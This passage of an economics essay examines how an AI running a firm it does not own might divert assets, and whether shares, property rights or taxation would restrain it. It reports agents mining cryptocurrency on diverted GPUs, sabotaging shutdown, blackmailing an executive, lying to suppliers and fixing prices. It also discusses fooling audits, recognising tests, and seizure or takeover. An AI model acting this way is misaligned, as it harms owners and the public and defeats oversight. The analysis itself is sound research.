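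An AI might cut the cost of expropriation in several ways. It could spread one large transfer over thousands of small purchases, each slightly above the market price. It could write a plausible business reason for each purchase, and it would not need to share the proceeds with human accomplices. Courts already find it hard to tell a bad price from a dishonest one, and some do not try to, as with the French court in the Peronnet case.

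Other features of AI would make diversion more expensive. An AI manager could leave a complete signed record of what it did, which most auditors never get, and the owners could hire another AI to read all of it. But the record of an overpriced purchase looks like the record of any other purchase, so someone still has to judge the price. Whether k rises or falls probably depends on whether the AI that checks the books is as capable as the one that keeps them, and on whether the two would collude.

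Bebchuk and colleagues' project model is less reassuring, because it sets no limit on the loss to owners that a controller with no stake would accept. In that model, an AI with no stake would accept a loss to the owners of $1 million or $1 billion to gain $1 worth of something it wanted.

An AI that wanted nothing for itself would get a payoff of zero from every project. The model therefore can't predict whether it would choose well or badly, and its choice would depend on its training and instructions. In this model, the whole value of the company can depend on whether the AI has no private goals or very weak ones.

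Neither model includes the chance of losing the job. Suppose that an AI could divert computing power worth B to it, that the owners would catch it with probability p, and that they would then shut it down or take away its key, which would cost it L. It diverts the computing power if B is greater than p × L. If B is $1 million and L is $20 million, a 10% chance of detection deters it because the expected loss is $2 million, but a 2% chance does not because the expected loss is only $400,000. The owners' loss affects this decision only if larger losses are easier to notice.

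### What an AI might want

All of this assumes that the AI would gain something by diverting money. A program with no goals beyond its instructions would have no reason to do so. It could still lose the owners' money by mistake or divert it for someone else. A hacker, a dishonest employee or the company that trained the AI might instruct it to favor a particular supplier. The private benefit would then go to whoever gave the instruction, and the AI's lack of a stake would be a poor guide to the owners' risk.

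Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents have goals in the limited sense that their actions tend to bring about certain results. Those goals come from training, instructions and accumulated memory, and nobody fully controls the combination. Whether the AI feels anything doesn't matter for this argument, because an agent that buys extra computing power to finish a task better costs its owners as much as one that enjoys having it.

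The most likely private benefits for an AI are computing power, influence and continued operation, and it can get all of them without taking money out of the company. It could rent more computers than the business needs, choose software that only it can run, or turn down a profitable sale of the company because the buyer would replace the AI. Each would look like an ordinary business decision, as buying a private aircraft for the chief executive does.

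The things an AI might want from running a firm also differ in how far money could replace them. An AI that wants computing power can buy it, so it might value dividends. An AI that wants to keep running a particular company would have little interest in dividends, just as a founder attached to a vision may refuse to sell at any price.

### How AI agents have behaved with money

In 2025 Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through chat. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The model sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It was incompetent and too eager to please, but it took nothing for itself. That model was much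 weaker than current ones.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. The model is told to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished with about $8,000 on average. It also lied to suppliers about competing offers, promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to send and, in a version with several competing machines, agreed with its rivals to fix prices. This conduct harmed customers and suppliers and would have benefited the machine's owner. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Byrd in which AI agents trained to trade stocks developed pump-and-dump schemes without being asked to. Such schemes drive up a share's price in order to sell the shares to others.

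These agents served the account they managed at the expense of outsiders. This is nearly the opposite of tunneling, but it could still hurt the owners, who may have to pay the fines.

A case closer to self-dealing involves ROME, an agent that a team at the Chinese company Alibaba was training to use software tools. The team found that ROME had, without instruction, diverted some of the graphics processors meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The team treated this as a side effect of training the agent to reach its targets by whatever actions worked. One incident cannot show how common such behavior is, but it shows that an agent can divert its owner's resources without being told to.

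Researchers have tested more directly whether models will disobey instructions in order to keep operating. In a Palisade Research experiment that Arbel and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often if the researchers told them they would never run again. In an Anthropic test the same year, a model working as an email assistant at a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs.

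Anthropic's researchers designed their scenario to leave the model few other options, and a model that resists shutdown may just be trying to finish its task. The motive may not matter much to owners, though. If continued operation acts as a private benefit, a manager with no stake in the firm's cash flows would give up any amount of the owners' money to keep running, unless something else restrained it.

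There is still little evidence from real businesses. Since April 2026, an AI agent called Luna has run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, where it sets prices and hires employees. Quinn describes it as an experiment in how much of a retail business an AI can manage on its own. It will show more about whether an AI can run a business than about whether it would be tempted to divert assets, because a small shop has very little worth diverting.

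### Which human restraints carry over

The Danish ban on distributing a foundation's profits to its directors would be easy to rewrite for an AI manager but hard to apply. A director who moves the foundation's money to a personal bank account has clearly broken the rule, but an AI that rents more computing power is using a normal business input, and an owner would have to work out how much the business needed. A fixed budget for computing power, set by someone other than the AI, would be closer to the Danish ban.

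Training influences an AI's behavior much as pay influences people's, so an AI that receives no pay is not automatically in the same position as the directors on fixed pay. If developers reward a model for profit, it may neglect whatever the reward leaves out, as Holmström and Milgrom predicted for employees. The vending-machine agent that kept a customer's refund fits that pattern.

Legal liability works poorly as a deterrent when an AI runs a firm it does not own. Arbel and colleagues rely on it to discipline A-corps because a company that harms a stranger pays damages, which leaves its AI manager with fewer resources. When the victim is the company itself, there is no other company to pay damages. Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, only the member could sue in the AIC's name, and a judgment against the AI would recover nothing. The owner might have a claim against the model's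 developer, but would probably have to show that the model was defective.

The threat of removal seems to restrain an AI more than a human trustee, though its force depends on how disruptive replacing the AI would be. A Danish foundation's directors are hard to dismiss, whereas the member of an AIC could retrain its AI manager overnight. But the member would have to run the business alone until naming a new AI agent, which the draft requires within 30 days. A member who had never run the business might tolerate a good deal of diversion before removing the AI. A replacement based on the same model might also behave the same way.

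Supervision could work better for an AI than for people, because owners can run a copy of it through a thousand simulated chances to steal before giving it access to the firm's assets, a test no foundation can give a candidate for its board. But a capable model may recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. Hansmann and Thomsen found that some distance between supervisors and managers is associated with better results, which suggests that copies of one model should not both run a company and audit it, since the auditor would not be independent of the manager.

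Reputation can still discourage theft when an AI runs the firm, but it works differently. A human trustee's reputation affects one career, but thousands of companies could use the same AI model, so a single discovered theft might lose its developer a great deal of business. The developer therefore has a strong reason to prevent theft, but this reason affects the AI's own choices only if training has made the AI care about the developer's interests or about its own future use.

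### Whether trained values could replace a stake

Developers can train an AI to care about the owners' interests. In the project model, suppose the AI owns no shares but gives each dollar of the owners' wealth a weight of λ, compared with a weight of 1 for each dollar of its own private benefit. Its payoff from a project is then λ(V − B) + B, the same as that of a human controller with a stake of λ. An AI with a λ of 0.1 would behave like a founder with 10% of the shares, and one with a λ of 1 would never choose a project that reduced total value. Because the AI owns no shares, the owners would keep all of the dividends in both cases.

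On this view, a stake is an expensive substitute for loyalty, and human founders need one because nobody can rewrite their preferences. The Danish foundations give the view some support, if loyalty to the founder's work guides their directors. A loyal controller also performs duties that a share of the profits does not reward, such as telling the owners bad news promptly.

The main reply is that nobody can observe λ. An owner can look up a founder's shareholding, but can only infer an AI's loyalty from its past behavior. Arbel and colleagues compare training to teaching a puppy not to urinate in the house. The puppy may learn only that the living room is off limits. Similarly, an AI that never stole in training may have learned loyalty, or it may have learned only not to steal in situations like those in training. Running a large company would present it with many unfamiliar situations. Developers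 also reward models for persisting until they reach a goal, which may strengthen the tendencies that loyalty has to counteract.

Training does not have to set λ perfectly, because an AI with a λ of 0.9 would accept a loss of total value of at most about 11 cents for each dollar of private benefit. The danger is a λ that is high in ordinary business but close to zero in some rare situation, such as a plan to replace the AI. Years of good conduct would then have reassured the owners, and the AI would have no cash-flow stake to deter it from expropriating them.

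Such failures would also tend to be correlated. Dishonest founders usually act independently, so investors can protect themselves by buying shares in many companies. But if one model ran a thousand companies and its loyalty failed under particular conditions, it could fail in all of them at once, and owning shares in many of them would be little protection.

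## Proposals to give AI a stake

Owners who cannot verify an AI's loyalty might try to give it a financial reason to look after their money. The most direct way is to give it shares in the firm it runs, so that it has a cash-flow stake like a founder's. Other proposals involve a stake in a looser sense. Several writers want the law to let AIs own property of any kind, which they could lose by breaking the rules. An AI might also have a stake in human society because it profits from what people produce, even if nobody has given it anything. All of these would give the AI something to lose, but only shares in the firm fit the corporate-finance argument, because they make the controller bear part of the firm's losses.

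### Giving the AI shares

A founder owns the company before anyone else does, so outside shareholders do not have to give up anything for the founder to have a stake. An AI starts with no shares, so its human owners would have to give it some of theirs. They would gain only if the resulting reduction in diversion were worth more than the shares they gave up.

La Porta and colleagues did not consider such a gift, so the following calculation extends their published quadratic model. An AI with a stake of α diverts a fraction s* = (1 − α)/k of the profits, where k is the strength of shareholder protection. The humans own the other 1 − α of the shares, so the fraction of profits they keep is

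(1 − α)(1 − s*) = (1 − α) − (1 − α)²/k.

If k is 2 or more, the human owners keep the most profit by giving the AI no stake (α = 0). If k is below 2, the best stake is α = 1 − k/2, which leaves the owners k/4 of the profits.

| Protection (k) | Humans keep if the AI has no stake | Best stake for the AI | Humans keep with the best stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
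| 1.5 | 33% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 75% | 12.5% |

When k is 10, giving the AI a tenth of the shares would reduce diversion from 10% of profits to 9%, but the owners would keep 82% of the profits instead of 90%. When k is 1, an AI with no stake takes everything, so a 50% stake leaves the owners with 25% instead of nothing, though the AI still diverts half of the profits. As k falls below 1, the owners have to give away most of the firm to save a small part of it. Better protection would help them more, since raising k from 1.5 to 2 increases what they keep from 33% to 50% without giving the AI any shares.

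This result depends on the AI bearing the whole cost of diversion. If the firm pays that cost instead, an AI with no stake would leave no dividends even when k is 10. The best stake is then about 42%, which leaves the humans with about 44% of the profits. The case for giving an AI shares is therefore strongest when little else deters the AI, perhaps because its owners cannot shut it down. But owners in that position might also be unable to stop it from taking more shares.

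If the AI had money of its own, selling it shares would cost the owners less, but it might not want to buy them. When k is 1, an AI with no stake gains 50 cents from each dollar of profit after the cost of diversion. If it bought half of the shares for 25 cents, the value of their dividends, it would gain only 37.5 cents overall. It would do better to avoid a large stake, like the acquirer in Burkart and colleagues' takeover model.

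### Whether the AI wants dividends

These figures assume that the AI values a dollar of dividends as much as a dollar it diverts. If it wants computing power that its owners will not let it buy, dividends may be worth much less to it. An AI that values dividends at a fifth of their face value would respond to a 50% stake as if it were a 10% stake, but the owners would still give up half the dividends.

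Training an AI to want money would create the problem that the shares are meant to solve, because an AI that does not want money has no reason to divert it for itself. A stake makes more sense for an AI that has come to want money despite its developer's efforts.

The owners could try to learn what an AI values by offering it real choices, for example between $1,000 to spend and a week of computing time. These choices might be a poor guide, since a model trained on human writing may choose money in a small test only because people usually do.

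The AI also has to believe that it will receive the money. Because it cannot legally own shares, a person or a trust would have to hold them for it. An AI that expected its owners to take the shares back would have little reason to protect their value.

### Vesting, copies and several firms

Companies often give executives shares that vest, meaning the executive loses them by leaving or misbehaving before a set date. The threat of losing unvested shares can deter an AI from diverting the firm's money much more than the resulting drop in the shares' value does. Suppose an AI has unvested shares worth $10 million, or 5% of a $200 million firm. If it diverts $1 million from the firm, its shares lose $50,000 of their value. If there is also a 20% chance that the owners will find out and cancel the shares, its expected loss rises by about $2 million.

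This extra deterrent disappears once the shares vest, so the owners would have to keep granting new ones. It also fails if the AI expects its developer to replace it before the vesting date. The owners could promise to spend the money on the AI's goals after its retirement, but that would matter only to an AI with goals beyond its own continued operation. The owners also get the shares back if they accuse the AI of misconduct, so even a well-behaved AI may doubt that it will receive them.

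A firm might run a thousand copies of the same AI. If all the copies want money for the same purpose, a joint stake of 10% deters each of them as much as it would deter a single AI. But if each copy cares only about its own account, splitting the stake equally gives each 0.01%, which deters almost nothing. The owners could cancel the whole stake if they catch any copy stealing. That would give the copies a reason to watch one another, but also a reason to cover up one another's thefts.

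Stakes in several firms can cause tunneling as well as prevent it. An AI that owned 10% of one firm and 60% of another would gain by moving money from the first to the second, like a family with unequal stakes in the firms of an Indian business group. Equal stakes would remove that incentive. If the AI owned 10% of each firm, moving $100 between them would lose it $10 and gain it at most $10. But if the firms were competitors, the AI would profit by keeping their prices high, so customers would pay for the protection that equal stakes give the owners.

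### Property rights and trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the legal right to own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them. Their main concern is violent conflict. An AI's developer can delete or retrain it if its goals turn out to differ from the developer's. An AI that cares about its goals therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down.

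Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with invented payoffs. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, although both get more if neither attacks than if both do.

They argue that a right not to be shut down would not reliably solve this. Humans would lose as much from such a right as the AI would gain, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it later. A contract not to fight would not work either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

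One proposal relies instead on ordinary trade, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In its example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Contracts make these small exchanges enforceable, and property rights let the AI keep what it earns.

The example ignores discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. Trading yields more than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. This condition is easy to meet if the two sides trade many times a day, but not if they trade once a year.

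Trade also does not remove the danger that mutual fear will lead to an attack. A side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by continuing to trade, so peace depends on each side believing that the other will not attack.

People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who could prepare her own tax return in half an hour but would lose $500 in fees, so she does better to pay a slower accountant $300. An AI might likewise hire people to maintain its computers, even if it could do the work better, because its computing time is more valuable when spent on other tasks. This works only if human labor does not use up whatever the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy, which people also need to live, would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

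The proposal comes closest to a cash-flow stake in its treatment of punishment. Salib and Goldstein point out that threats cannot deter an AI that expects to be deleted anyway, but a court can fine an AI that owns something. However, an AI with $10 million in the bank and no shares loses money only if it is caught, whereas a shareholder loses money whenever the firm does. Property rights could even make tunneling more attractive, because an AI with its own bank account can store the money and lawfully spend it.

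Some evidence suggests that a financial stake can change how people treat a rival group. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment by Jha and Shayo, who gave Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. The participants became more likely to vote for peace. An AI might respond differently, since the shares may have worked partly by drawing voters' attention to what the conflict cost.

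Wealth also gives an AI power. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the rights to copy themselves, improve themselves and keep their activities private, because an AI that quickly became much stronger might gain more from attack than from trade. Even without those rights, an AI that lawfully buys computing power becomes more capable. One that hires enough lawyers and lobbyists may become hard to fine, which matters because the threat of losing property deters an AI only while someone can still take that property away.

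Property rights also do not protect people from bad bargains. An AI that was much better at persuasion could get most of a person's property through contracts the person willingly signed, and courts would enforce them. Courts could cancel unfair contracts, but only if they recognized them as unfair, which is already hard in cases of tunneling.

### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs have a reason to respect human property even if human labor is worth nothing to them. If a group of AIs seized everything people owned, every other AI would wonder whether it might be next. AIs would then invest less and be less willing to work for one another, and even those that gained from the seizure might end up poorer.

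The essay compares this to Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could defeat Alaska in a war, and they have enough votes to amend the Constitution and take its residents' property. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody else would then feel that their own property was safe.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan objected that AIs could distinguish owners who still do useful work from those who do not, so useful AIs would have nothing to fear if only useless humans lost their property. Assadi replied that most AIs would expect newer ones to make them obsolete too and would want to keep their savings when that happened, much as workers who plan to retire have a reason to support pensioners' rights.

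This reply is weaker for the most capable AIs, which might never expect to become obsolete. Filan suggested that they could also seize the computers of weaker AIs and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might destroy their own computers first, or refuse to work for any AI that had taken part in a seizure. The humans' safety would then depend on whether the strongest AIs still needed the weaker ones.

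AIs might also respect one another's property under an agreement that leaves humans out. People do not extend property rights to pigs, and as Filan pointed out, they do not spare pigs in the hope that future AIs will follow their example. Assadi thinks humans would be in a better position than pigs because they can understand and keep agreements, and because AIs would join a legal system that already protects humans. Amazon, for example, is far more sophisticated than a beach ice cream seller but does not seize the seller's stock. Assadi argues that denying AIs any rights would make them more likely to see humans as a separate group to unite against.

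The argument holds only if many AIs with different abilities join the economy gradually. Assadi accepts that it fails if a single AI quickly outgrows everyone else, or if AIs coordinate so well that they do not need property rights among themselves. In the AXRP interview, Assadi guessed that the risk of human extinction or enslavement was roughly 5% to 10% with AI property rights, and perhaps twice that without them.

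Even if other property owners' fear of being next prevented open seizure, it might do little to stop tunneling. An AI that overpays its own supplier by 3% does not frighten other owners, because they are unlikely to hear about it. Stock markets have survived in many countries where controllers regularly take money from outside shareholders.

Assadi also expects property rights to give developers a commercial reason to make AIs loyal. If an AI could keep its wages, its developer would recover the cost of training only if the AI chose to hand some over. Filan replied that a developer who could train an AI to do that could probably train it to do whatever else people wanted, and would have less need for property rights. Assadi agreed in part, but expected later generations of AIs to drift from their developers' values, and wanted the legal protections in place before that happened.

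One compromise would give the developer a share of the AI's income. The AI would then be in the position of a controller, with the developer as its outside shareholder. If the AI kept 70% of its declared income and k was 2, the quadratic model implies that it would hide 15% of what it earned.

### AIs as taxpayers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also wants AIs to have a reason to support human institutions, but is mainly concerned with taxes. Patel expects AIs to outcompete people in nearly all work. People would then live on investments and on government payments funded by taxing AIs. Both sources of income depend on AIs continuing to obey the law.

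Patel compares taxing AIs to taxing American workers to support pensioners. Someone with a six-figure salary gives up roughly 20% of it to older people. Most workers pay because it is easier than emigrating or becoming outlaws, and few pay out of love for pensioners. At a tax rate of 99%, many would leave. Patel concludes that people should tax AIs moderately and treat them well. He also argues that an AI that abandoned human society would fall behind those that stayed and leased people's factories.

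This argument holds only if obeying the law is the AI's best option, whether or not it owns shares in any firm. Patel's point about factories is strongest at the beginning, when people own nearly all of them, and weakens as AIs build or buy their own.

Pensioners also vote, and the government that collects taxes for them depends on human workers. A commenter on Patel's essay argued that groups that lose economic power rarely keep political power, citing the European aristocracy. If that is right, people who live on taxes might not be able to keep collecting them.

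### An AI that lives off human output

An AI too powerful for anyone to tax or punish could still have a reason to restrain itself. The economist Mancur Olson developed the underlying idea to explain why people might prefer one thief to many. In 1920s China, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily but also suppressed roaming bandits. Most people there apparently much preferred him to the bandits, according to *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993).

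A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will take whatever is left. A bandit who stays and keeps the others out can collect more over time by taking only part of what people produce, since they then have a reason to produce more. Olson says such a ruler has an *encompassing interest*, meaning a stake in the whole economy that comes from taking a share of its income.

That share determines how much damage the ruler will accept. A ruler who collects a third of national income stops raising taxes when the last dollar collected reduces that income by three dollars, because the ruler's share of the loss is then one dollar. For a lobby whose members earn 1% of national income, the limit is a loss of a hundred dollars for each dollar gained. Bebchuk and Kastiel's rule for controllers works the same way.

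*Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (McGuire, 2015) extends a model that McGuire and Olson published in 1996. In the model, rulers who also own part of the private economy bear more of the damage their taxes cause, so they take less. If they own enough, they tax only to pay for public goods such as roads and courts. An AI that owned much of the economy might therefore take less of the rest, though people would own less to begin with. Owners who give an AI shares in their firm face the same trade-off.

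Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies Olson's reasoning to a single AI that cares nothing for people and that nobody can punish or escape. Each year it can seize everything people have produced, tax them, or trade with them. It never trades, because taxing brings in more. Its choice between taxing and seizing depends on four quantities:

- S is what it gets by seizing everything in the first year.
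- s is the smaller amount it gets in each later year, when people have less reason to produce.
- T is what it gets every year by taxing.
- δ is the value it puts today on a dollar it will receive next year.

Taxing every year is worth T/(1 − δ) to the AI, and seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose an AI could either seize $100 this year and only $10 in each later year, or take $40 in tax every year. Seizing brings in $60 more than taxing this year, but $30 less in each later year. The AI will choose to tax if it values next year's dollar at 67 cents or more today.

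Thompson also considers AIs in less dominant positions. If people can move some of their production to a rival AI's territory, the same inequality determines whether the local AI takes everything or little enough to keep them from leaving. If an AI has only one chance to take goods, people can protect themselves by producing no more than they need to live on. An AI that is patient enough will then pay in advance for anything extra, since it cannot steal goods that do not exist yet. Thompson bases this argument on Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial Africa. The argument assumes that the AI cannot force people to work.

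The AI's patience is therefore crucial. Thompson expects a digital AI to be very patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects people to retrain it next month, or a rival to replace it, may be impatient. Olson explains that a king who expects to rule for only one more year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. Keeping the power to shut an AI down may therefore make it more likely to seize what it can, unless the threat is strong enough to deter it altogether.

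The other crucial condition is that the AI needs what people produce. If it could run the seized farms and factories itself and earn 35 a year from them instead of 10, it would have to value next year's dollar at 92 cents or more to prefer taxing. If it could earn more than 40, it would seize everything, however patient it was. A patient AI also has more reason to spend years building machines that replace people. Thompson argues that people would keep a comparative advantage in routine work, but that advantage does not protect people if the AI needs the energy they use, as Salib and Goldstein accept.

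Thompson also discusses an AI that needs nothing from people but might harm them through pollution, and suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. But they may have nothing to pay with, because an AI that doesn't need anything from them may not want anything they own.

Even when the conditions hold, people may do badly. Thompson acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to slavery, since an AI that owned people would feed and educate them only as far as this raised their output. The AI might encourage people to produce more by promising to limit what it takes. But Olson points out that nobody can fully trust such a promise from a ruler powerful enough to break it.

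In the model, an AI also has no reason to leave anything to people who produce nothing. Outside shareholders of a firm run by a dominant AI could easily be among them. They supplied money in the past, and if the firm never needs to raise more, the AI loses nothing by keeping their dividends. Under Thompson's argument, people who work are therefore better protected than people who only own shares.
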